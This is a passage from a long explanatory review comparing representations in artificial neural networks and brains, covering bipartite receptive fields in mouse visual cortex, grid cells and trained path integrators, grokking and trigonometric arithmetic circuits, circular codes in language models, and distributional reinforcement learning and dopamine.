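1. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons with two-photon calcium imaging.
2. Overnight, they trained four copies of a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, to predict each neuron's responses. Additional parts of the model corrected for eye movements, running and pupil size.
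3. They used the average of the four copies to create images that should strongly activate particular neurons.
4. On the second day, they found the same neurons again and showed the mouse the new images.

The twin is an encoding model, but its network learned from the mouse's own neurons instead of a separate task such as naming objects. For 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correction for noise. The square of this correlation implies that the twin captures about half the explainable variance. Its predictions are good but inexact, so the second day's recordings are essential.

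Earlier inception loops had looked for the single image that excites a neuron most. That image shows what the neuron prefers, but not which changes it tolerates. Ding and colleagues therefore created 20 "varied exciting inputs" for each neuron by minimising

average of max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ / *r*\*, 0) − *λ* × smallest distance between any two images

Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *i*, *r*\* is the predicted response to the best image, and *λ* sets the weight given to variety. If the best image gives a response of 10, an image that gives 7 has a penalty of 0.15 and one that gives 9 has none. The rest of the formula pushes the two most similar images apart. Using the average distance instead would have let the images form a few tight clusters.

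Ding and colleagues adapted this method from a 2018 study of artificial networks by Cadena and colleagues. Santiago Cadena and Alexander Ecker worked on both that study and the mouse study, so the borrowing is clear. Neuroscience took feature visualization from interpretability, which had earlier taken tuning curves from neuroscience.

### A receptive field in two parts

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus can affect the neuron. Unlike simple cells, complex cells still respond when an edge or stripe shifts within the receptive field. The researchers' method produced 20 nearly identical images for simulated simple cells. For simulated complex cells, it produced the same stripes in different positions, as expected.

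Some of the mouse neurons resembled simple cells, and a few resembled complex cells. Many had a receptive field with two parts, and Ding and colleagues call these bipartite cells. In the fixed part, the neuron responded strongly only to one pattern. In the variable part, it responded to a particular texture even when the texture was shifted, so almost any piece cut from a larger sheet of that texture would excite it.

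On the second day, across 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the twin's target of at least 85%. The shortfall was statistically significant but small compared with that of two sets of control images. The researchers made one set by changing the best image in random directions and chose the other from natural photographs. Both sets were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, but produced much weaker responses.

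They then tested the two-part description by building images from it. One set filled the whole receptive field with a texture, and another kept the fixed part of the best image and filled only the variable part with a texture.

| Images shown to the mice | Response, as a share of the response to the varied images |
|---|---|
| Random changes to the best image | 55% |
| Similar pieces of natural photographs | 63% |
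| Texture across the whole field | 31% |
| Texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% |

The two-part images came closest by a wide margin. Masking the variable part of the best image reduced the response to 33%, and masking the fixed part reduced it to 74%.

Several controls make it unlikely that the method created the division. Calcium imaging can mix signals from neighbouring cells, but recordings with Neuropixels probes gave similar results. Neither eye movements nor the familiar centre-surround arrangement explained the two parts. The images stayed similar when the researchers changed the twin's design or the way they synthesised images. The tolerance would be trivial if the mice's eyesight were too poor to distinguish the varied images, but a decoder using V1 activity could distinguish two of a neuron's images with a median accuracy of 80%.

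Most of the closed-loop experiments used neurons chosen for their high tolerance, so the averages may not describe V1 as a whole. Ding and colleagues report that the findings also held for randomly selected neurons. The neurons fell along a continuum between simple and complex cells, so "bipartite cell" describes a tendency more than a separate type.

### Texture and object boundaries

The neurons resemble the network's detectors in the frequencies they prefer. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, 76.5% preferred a higher frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse. The same analysis of simulated simple and complex cells found only tiny differences, in opposite directions, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the bias.

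However, frequency alone only weakly predicts how strongly a neuron responds. When the researchers put pieces of natural photographs into one part of the receptive field, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. The signs fit the theory, but the details of each pattern also matter a great deal. Swapping a neuron's preferred texture for another neuron's reduced its response to 74%.

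To test whether the neurons might help detect boundaries, Ding and colleagues gave the twin more than a million pieces of bird photographs in which people had outlined the bird. The pieces that excited a neuron most tended to have an outline that matched the division between the neuron's two parts. The researchers then replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns. In this test, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to an image with a boundary, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells responded most to a single pattern. Three of the four sets of striped images had boundaries, which makes the high figure less surprising. A more informative result is that 39.2% of the neurons responded most to a boundary defined only by frequency, compared with 21.6% for one defined only by orientation.

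These boundary results are the twin's predictions, not recordings of mice looking at the same pictures, although the twin had done well on other artificial images. They also do not show that mice use these neurons to separate objects from backgrounds. Behavioural studies have found that mice can use texture for this, but an experimenter would have to silence bipartite cells to learn whether they contribute.

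### Connections between the mouse neurons

Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset to compare neurons' tolerance with their connections. They built a digital twin of the MICrONS mouse and calculated a diversity index for each neuron, which is about 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. They then examined 706 connected pairs, in which the sending cell was always one of only 19 neurons. The controls were 18,162 pairs in which the sending cell's axon passed close to the other cell without forming a synapse.

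On average, the receiving neuron's index was 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in the controls. Neurons with a lower index also formed more synapses per unit of distance that their axons ran alongside other cells. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy within a single layer of V1, in which neurons with little tolerance feed neurons with more. The direction is plausible and fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that complex cells combine the outputs of simple cells. But the 0.02 difference between connected pairs and controls is very small, its p-value was 0.04, and only 19 sending neurons contributed to it, so the hierarchy needs confirmation as proofreaders complete more axons.

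### How close the match is

The network units and the mouse neurons have several things in common, but they are not the same detector.

| | Network units | Mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Finer side | Fine texture in general | A particular texture, in almost any position |
| Coarser side | Coarse texture in general | A particular pattern in a fixed position |
| How common | Fifteen units in one layer | A tendency in about three-quarters of sampled neurons |
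| Link to boundaries | Weights into boundary detectors | Predictions from a digital twin |
| Built from | Separate fine and coarse parts | Unknown |

The most important difference is that, on the coarser side, the network's units receive input from a group that responds to low frequencies of many kinds, whereas the mouse neurons respond only to a specific pattern in a specific place. "Fine" detail was also coarser in the mouse work. In the test with striped patterns, a high frequency was one cycle every 6 to 16 degrees, while a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. The twin received its images at 64 × 36 pixels, so it could not have picked up anything like a hummingbird's head feathers.

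The twin is a further complication because it is a convolutional network, like InceptionV1, and such networks may represent certain patterns more easily than others. The recordings from living mice largely address this concern for the two-part receptive field, but less so for boundaries, where the evidence depends on the twin. Other species may also differ from mice. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that mouse V1 neurons prefer more complicated patterns than the simple striped patches that describe primate V1 well.

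### Whether the network result prompted the experiment

The network result came early enough that it could have influenced the mouse study. Olah and colleagues described the detectors in March 2020, and the detailed account followed in January 2021. Ding presented an early version of the mouse work, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, at a conference in March 2022.

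There is no evidence that the network detectors led Ding and colleagues to their finding in mice. They cite the detectors only in their discussion, as a close parallel, and say they did the study because neuroscientists lacked a general way to find out which changes a neuron tolerates. Their search made no assumption about fine and coarse textures, so even someone who knew about the detectors could not easily have steered it towards them. Knowing about them could still have affected which follow-up tests the team chose. On the available evidence, the team borrowed the image-synthesis method, but the finding may be a case of convergence that researchers noticed afterwards.

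Interpretations of the parallel differ in strength. An earlier version of the paper, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), mentioned the parallel in its abstract and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both. Writing about such parallels in general, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) went further. It said that discoveries in artificial networks were starting to foreshadow results in neuroscience, and it treated the growing number of matches in both directions as evidence for a very strong form of universality.

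A list of matches can't support such a strong claim without a count of the features that have no counterpart. The high-low frequency detectors are only one case, though they are better evidence than most because the feature was unexpected.

Two further experiments could show how close this resemblance is. Researchers could generate varied exciting inputs for the fifteen network units and check whether the coarser side also requires a fixed pattern. This would be quick because they can calculate the gradients directly. They could also use the MICrONS connections to check whether bipartite cells receive input from neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They should if they are wired like the network units, but the current mouse data don't show whether they do.

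## Periodic codes for position and number

Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, were already well known when researchers began training networks to reproduce them. High-low frequency detectors, by contrast, were found in a network before anyone had predicted them. Researchers could easily have kept adjusting the grid-cell networks until the right pattern appeared, and they have argued since 2022 about whether that happened. Similar repeating codes have also appeared in networks that do arithmetic, where nobody had built them in.

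### Grid cells

In 2005, Hafting and colleagues reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. This region sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire in one or a few parts of a room. A grid cell fires in many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each firing spot has six neighbours.

*Hexagons all the way down*, a mathematical study of grid cells, models the pattern as three sets of parallel waves added together. Apart from a scaling factor, a cell's activity at position *x* is

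cos(*k*₁ · (*x* − *p*)) + cos(*k*₂ · (*x* − *p*)) + cos(*k*₃ · (*x* − *p*))

Each *k* sets the direction of one wave and the spacing of its crests. The three directions are 60 degrees apart, and *p* shifts the whole pattern across the floor. The cell is most active where the crests of all three waves coincide.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews twenty years of work on grid cells. These cells belong to modules. All the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor evenly. A rat has only a few modules, each with its own spacing. Early measurements suggested that the spacing grows by a constant factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 from one module to the next, but recording several modules at once is hard, and the constant factor is now in doubt.

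Most theories hold that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, a rat that runs three metres east and then two metres north in the dark can use path integration to work out the way back. In the most precise experiment, Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from the brain region containing grid cells in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

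Dorrell and Whittington called the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Reviewers for the journal eLife objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and that animals still navigate in large and three-dimensional spaces, where the grid pattern is weaker. The two agreed they had overstated the case but still think path integration is the best explanation.

### One position from several periods

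A single grid cell can't tell an animal where it is, because it fires in many places. The other cells in its module don't help, since the whole module repeats at the same distance. Combining modules solves the problem. Take a corridor with 60 positions, numbered from 0 to 59, and three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions. Each module has one cell for each step of its cycle, which makes 12 cells in total. The active cell in each module gives the remainder after dividing the position by the module's period. For an animal at position 38, the modules narrow down the possibilities as follows:

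| Module repeats every | Remainder | Positions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 positions | 2 | 20 positions, from 2 to 59 |
| 4 positions | 2 | 2, 14, 26, 38, 50 |
| 5 positions | 3 | 38 |

Twelve cells therefore represent as many positions as 60 place cells that each mark one position. Updating the code is also simple, because no module needs information from the others. If the animal moves seven steps forward, each module advances by seven and wraps around, which gives remainders of 0, 1 and 0. Only position 45 has those remainders.

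Cells that each fired in several random places could distinguish even more positions. But the brain would then have to learn a separate rule for every combination of active cells, because knowing that one cell was active wouldn't determine which cell should come next. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that an animal can easily update as it moves. But the code is sensitive to small errors. If the last module in the example gives 4 instead of 3, the estimate jumps from 38 to 14.

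### The torus

In the corridor, each module works like a circle because its last cell is followed by its first. Neuroscientists had already proposed such a ring for head-direction cells, which signal the direction an animal is facing. In these models, connections between cells keep activity in a single bump on the ring, and two other groups of cells push the bump one way or the other as the animal turns. Experiments have since confirmed a circuit of this kind in fruit flies.

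As an animal moves across a floor, the activity of a grid-cell module wraps around in two directions, like a video game in which a character who leaves by the right edge returns on the left, and one who leaves by the top returns at the bottom. Joining both pairs of edges produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Continuous attractor network models predict that the connections between grid cells keep the cells' activity on this surface.

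Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested the prediction with Neuropixels probes. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. At any moment, the firing rates of 149 cells are a point in a 149-dimensional space. The researchers reduced these points to the six dimensions in which the activity varied most and examined the shape they formed.

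They identified the shape using persistent cohomology, which places a ball around every point, expands all the balls at once, and records which holes appear between them and how long each hole lasts. Brief holes are usually noise. A torus should have one connected piece, two lasting loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this signature while the rats foraged in an open arena, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

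This result alone is not very surprising, because if all the cells in a module have the same hexagonal pattern, shifted by different amounts, their joint activity has to repeat in two directions as the animal crosses the floor. Gardner and colleagues therefore also recorded the rats on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the patterns of individual cells. The cells' joint activity still formed a torus, and each cell kept its position on it.

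The torus probably comes from the connections in the circuit, as the attractor models predict. The best evidence is that it persists in sleeping rats, without sensory input or changes in position that could produce it. It appeared in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One of the modules that lacked it had only 72 recorded cells, which may have been too few.

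*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus in mice too, even though their heads were fixed and they could only run on a wheel. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025), di Sarra, Jha and Roudi found that shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus, while larger shifts of up to half a second disrupted it. They conclude that neural oscillations play a key part in the torus's appearance, so a clear torus in the data may reflect these oscillations as well as the wiring.

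### Networks trained to track position

Attractor models produce hexagonal grids because modelers chose the connections to produce them, so they show how a brain could make the pattern but not why it would. To find out whether learning to track position leads to grids, researchers began training recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step and so can retain information about position.

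In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to track the position of a simulated animal. At each of 500 time steps, the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output its *x* and *y* coordinates. Training penalised errors, large input and output weights, and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, in a grid-like pattern. Others responded near walls or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal neurons do. The wall units appeared first during training and the grid-like ones later, roughly the order in which the corresponding cells appear in young rats.

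The match was incomplete, however. In a square arena, the network's lattices were mostly rectangular, whereas a rat's are triangular even in a square room. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats may differ because they have also lived in spaces of other shapes.

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network and reported grid units similar to those in mammals. Agents that used the network could also take shortcuts. However, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) later found that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. A grid score measures how hexagonal a pattern is, and is high if the pattern matches itself after a rotation of 60 degrees but not after one of 30 or 90.

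Sorscher's team had published an early version of their own theory in 2019, as *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. Their networks had to predict the activity of artificial place cells instead of coordinates. Three quite different designs, including one that did no path integration, gave the same results:

| Artificial place cells | Network's activations | Learned pattern |
|---|---|---|
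| Broad, with no surround | Positive or negative | Square grid |
| Centre and surround | Positive or negative | Irregular |
| Centre and surround | Never negative | Hexagonal grid |

An artificial place cell with a centre and surround is active at its preferred position and suppressed in a ring around it. The activity of a set of such cells varies most strongly at one spatial frequency, so a network can reproduce it most efficiently with waves of that frequency. The waves could run in any direction, but requiring activations to be zero or more favours three directions. Dorrell and Whittington credit the following explanation to Dordek and colleagues. The sum of the three waves in a hexagonal grid ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs a smaller constant added to keep it from going negative, and it has a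 higher peak.

### The objection to the training targets

If the training targets already favour one spatial frequency, the grids may be weak evidence about path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to test this. They varied the design, the training method and the form of the output, and concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Very few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted if just one unit had a high grid score.

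No grids appeared when the networks had to output coordinates or the activity of ordinary bell-shaped place cells. Grids appeared only when the place cells had a surround, and reliably only when the surround followed a particular formula, which the earlier studies had used in their code but not described in their papers. A dense search of 1,086 runs tested the formula that those papers did describe. One run did better than the formula from the code, but two repeats of it with different random seeds failed.

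The grids also lacked some important properties. Each network developed only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the artificial place cells. Real place cells have no suppressed ring, and they vary in the number and size of the areas where they fire. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

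Sorscher's team replied in November 2022. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, they argued that their theory had correctly predicted when grids would appear and when they would not. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this conceded their main point. The theory is about the frequencies in the training targets, and a simple network with no information about movement also develops grids when trained on the same targets. They added that even the theory's conditions did not reliably produce grids, and that networks without negative activations often learned square grids alongside hexagonal ones.

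The two sides agree about much of the evidence, and it contradicts the strong claim that a network trained to path-integrate will naturally develop hexagonal grids. Thousands of networks learned to path-integrate without developing such grids, and grids also appeared in other networks that did not path-integrate. Sorscher's theory is better supported as an explanation of which targets can lead to grids. It would explain real grid cells only if the brain used such targets, and there is no evidence that it does.

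### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration still matters for the orientation of the lattices. Models without it can produce hexagons, but the lattices fall into two groups oriented 30 degrees apart, which nobody has seen in animals. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. This makes sense, because a module can use one rule for every step only if all its cells repeat in the same way.

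To get several modules, the objective function also has to stop rewarding a network for separating two positions once their representations are far enough apart. The network then concentrates on positions that it might still confuse. Dorrell and Whittington call objectives of this kind nonlinear. When there are too few neurons to give every position its own place cell, the best codes are:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
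|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

They know of only two models that develop several modules without having them built in. One is their own, and the other comes from Schaeffer's group, who had been the main critics. Both use the same nonlinear objective. The critics therefore hold that trained networks can produce grid cells, but only under the right constraints.

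Rats also have conjunctive cells, which fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal is heading in a certain direction. In attractor models, these cells move the bump of activity, and measurements of connections in the brain fit this role. In the trained recurrent networks that researchers have examined, units with band-like patterns instead track movement along separate directions, and the networks can track position without their grid units. The grids in these networks seem to be a by-product of the training targets.

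*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes networks that developed both grid cells and place cells without an explicit movement signal. Their sensory input changed smoothly along each path, so they may have been able to infer movement from it. Hiding a large share of this input removed the grid cells but left the place cells.

One eLife reviewer raised the more general problem that a modeller who searches at once for the function of grid cells and the settings that produce them will tend to choose settings that favour the expected answer. Dorrell and Whittington reply that every theory has settings, and that a model is useful if it keeps making good predictions within its range. That is reasonable, but the predictions have to be about something the modeller wasn't already trying to reproduce. By that standard, the alignment within modules is better evidence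 than the hexagons.

### Grokking

Small networks that learn arithmetic are a cleaner example of a periodic code, because researchers trained them for another reason and only later discovered the code. In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of mathematical operations, holding back part of each table as a test. One operation was division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Within 1,000 steps, the network got almost every training example right but did badly on the rest of the table, so it appeared to have memorised the examples. When training continued for about a million steps, the network became almost perfect on the examples it had never seen.

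Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. They found that weight decay, which pushes all the weights towards zero during training, was especially good at producing it. But they could not say what had changed inside the network.

### How a network adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered this for one task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a single-block transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. After the network grokked the task, they worked out its method from its weights and activations.

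The network places the numbers around circles. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k* / 113. The method has three steps:

1. The network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), which are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer multiply these together to add the angles, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine.
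3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the results for several frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

A smaller sum shows why this works. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 is 1. At frequency 1, each number is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The identity gives

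(−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) ≈ 0.62

which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The last step then compares the possible answers at three frequencies:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

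All the waves peak together at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere, an effect called constructive interference. With 113 numbers, frequency 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is only slightly less. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies. Grid cells use several modules to resolve ambiguity about location, but in this network each frequency already gives every number its own position on the circle, because 113 is prime. The extra frequencies instead make the right answer stand out.

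Both the network's weights and ablation experiments support this account. The weights that turn numbers into vectors contained little besides a few frequencies, and most units in the feed-forward layer followed a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its predictions got worse, while removing everything else improved them. This showed that the network uses these frequencies, which a probe alone could not have shown.

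Because the researchers knew the method, they could measure its progress in two ways before the network's test results improved. The restricted loss is the network's error when it keeps only the five frequencies, so it tests the general method alone. The excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, which shows how well it could do by memorising. The two measures showed three phases. The network memorised the examples over the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It then gradually built the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400, while test accuracy stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped only in the final phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

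The method therefore developed gradually, even though the improvement looked sudden. Weight decay probably favours it because a general rule can give the right answers with smaller weights than memorised sums. The explanation is unusually complete, but it covers a tiny network and a task with an exact mathematical structure, so grokking in other networks could have other causes.

### The clock and the pizza

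In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the same circles can support a different method. They called the method that adds angles the clock. The alternative, the pizza, averages the two points and determines the answer from the midpoint's position.

A clock face illustrates the method. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4, and both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint between 7 and 11, which add up to 18, or 6 modulo 12, lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite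 on another.

This weakness let the researchers tell the methods apart. In a pizza network, confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, but in a clock network it hardly does. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while those whose attention was fixed, so that they simply added the two inputs' vectors, tended to learn the pizza method. Some networks used a mixture of the two, or several pizza computations in parallel. Both kinds of network arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who looked only at the arrangement might have concluded that they worked the same way.

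### Circles and helices in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, even though training on ordinary text would not obviously lead a model to arrange numbers this way. They searched for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to belong together, then examined the shape of each group.

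They also gave models problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems. When the researchers changed only a day's position on the circle, the model's answer tended to change to match, so the model was using the circle. GPT-2 also had clear circles, but it solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems. Evidently a model can form a circle without being able to calculate with it, perhaps because Monday appears in similar contexts to Tuesday and Sunday.

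Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in three mid-sized models. They found that each number's representation fits a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 38, the position on the circle with period 2 indicates that the number is even, and the position on the circle with period 10 indicates that it ends in 8. These periods suit the decimal system.

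To test the helix, the researchers replaced a model's activations with ones calculated from the fitted curve, and the model could still do many of the sums. They proposed that the models add numbers with a version of the clock method, in which attention heads bring the helices for the two inputs to the end of the sum and feed-forward layers build a helix for the answer. The evidence for the clock is weaker than the evidence for the helix, because they could not identify exactly how the units multiply the sines and cosines, the step that distinguishes the clock from other methods.

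### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task closer to finding a position in space. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will break. If a line holds 50 characters and already has 44, a word that needs 8 more, including the space, must go on the next line. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this, even though it receives tokens rather than individual letters and so has to learn how long each token is and keep a running total.

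The researchers averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The averages formed a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The winding makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than they would be on a straight line, without using the 150 dimensions needed to give each of 150 counts its own direction. Several attention heads each contribute part of the curve.

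The model represents the line's width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads detect the approaching end of a line by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that the two match best when the count is slightly less than the width. Different heads respond at different distances from the edge. The model then combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word to determine whether the word fits. Ablating the dimensions that held the count mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks.

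Gurnee and colleagues also created something like a visual illusion by inserting "@@" into ordinary text. These characters often mark a position in listings of code changes. Some of the heads that count from the last line break attended to them instead, and the model became worse at predicting where the line should end.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the features on the curve with place cells because each feature is active over a limited range of counts, as a place cell is active in part of a room. Together, the features cover the whole line. Their ranges widen as the count grows, much as animals perceive larger numbers less precisely. The researchers also compared the units that detect the end of a line with neurons that respond near the edge of a space.

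The resemblance to place cells may come partly from the method. The researchers found these features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose features are never negative and are usually inactive. Dorrell and Whittington report that place cells are the best code for position when activity can't be negative and neurons are plentiful. A large dictionary of features has much the same constraints, so it would probably divide any smooth curve into overlapping ranges. The curve is better evidence about the model itself, because the researchers also found it by averaging activations, without the dictionary. Units that look like place cells have also appeared in image-recognition networks with random weights, which is another reason not to infer much from the resemblance.

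### Shared task or shared mechanism

A mathematical argument in Dorrell and Whittington's review suggests why periodic codes are so common. Suppose that *g*(*x*) is the code for position *x*, and that a movement of *d* always changes the code in the same way:

*g*(*x* + *d*) = *W*(*d*) *g*(*x*)

The table of weights *W*(*d*) depends on the movement but not on the starting position. With a limited number of neurons, a code can satisfy the equation only if it consists of a small number of waves. A point on a circle satisfies the equation because a movement of *d* turns the point through the same angle wherever it starts.

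Addition modulo 113 is almost the same problem, with *a* as the position and *b* as the movement. So is counting days of the week, since moving two days ahead requires the same shift from Monday as from Friday. A rat and a transformer could therefore both develop circular codes because they have to apply the same change from any starting point. In Marr's terms, this explains a match in the goal and in part of the representation, but it doesn't show whether the procedures match.

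Systems with similar periodic codes often use them differently, at least where researchers have been able to examine the procedure. The clock and pizza algorithms use the same circles to add numbers in different ways. Recurrent networks with hexagonal grids can track position using band-like units, whereas the brain appears to use conjunctive cells. The periods also have different origins. Those in language models match the calendar and the decimal system, which people invented, while nothing comparable sets the spacing of a rat's grid cells. There is also no evidence that a language model's helix is maintained by anything like the circuit that keeps a rat's grid-cell activity on a torus during sleep.

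Shifting one period at a time would test for a closer similarity. In the corridor example, moving only the module with a period of 5 forward by one step changes the position from 38 to 14 and leaves the other two remainders unchanged. Researchers can make the same kind of change to one circle of a language model's helix and check whether the answer is wrong by the predicted amount. In a rat, they would have to control one module's cells without disturbing the others, then see whether the animal searches for its goal in the predicted wrong place.

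## Distributional reinforcement learning and dopamine neurons

In 2017, distributional reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on video games, though the reasons were unclear. In 2020, a team of AI researchers and neuroscientists reported signs of the same method in the dopamine neurons of mice.

### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as an animal or a program, uses rewards to learn which actions to take. A reward may come long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with this by comparing each prediction with the next one, so the agent can learn before it knows the final outcome. Let *V*(*t*) be the agent's prediction, at time *t*, of all the reward still to come. The prediction error is

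*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward received and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then changes *V*(*t*) by a fraction of the error, so that a positive error raises the prediction and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose that a light is always followed by a drop of juice worth 1, and that *γ* is 1. Nothing predicts the light, so the prediction is zero just before the light appears.

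| Event | Error |
|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice arrives, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the reward. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward didn't come when it was due, their firing dropped well below its normal rate at that moment.

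Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast a prediction error, which other parts of the brain use to learn. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that an initial study of the idea was rejected seven times before it came out in 1996. The early recordings were only correlational. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports newer support from an experiment in which researchers replaced a mouse's natural rewards with direct stimulation of its dopamine axons.

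In the 1997 account, different dopamine neurons responded in much the same way, so a single error signal seemed to be enough.

### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average return, meaning the average total discounted reward from a given point on, so it gives the same value, 5, to a situation that always leads to 5 points and to one that leads to 0 or 10 with equal chance. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) instead trained a network to predict the probability of each possible return.

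The C51 agent uses 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. After each step, it takes the distribution predicted for the next situation and replaces every return *z* with *r* + *γz*. If the reward *r* is 1 and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, a return of 4 becomes 4.6. This falls halfway between two possible returns, 4.4 and 4.8, so the algorithm splits its probability equally between them. Training then moves the network's prediction for the current situation towards this new distribution.

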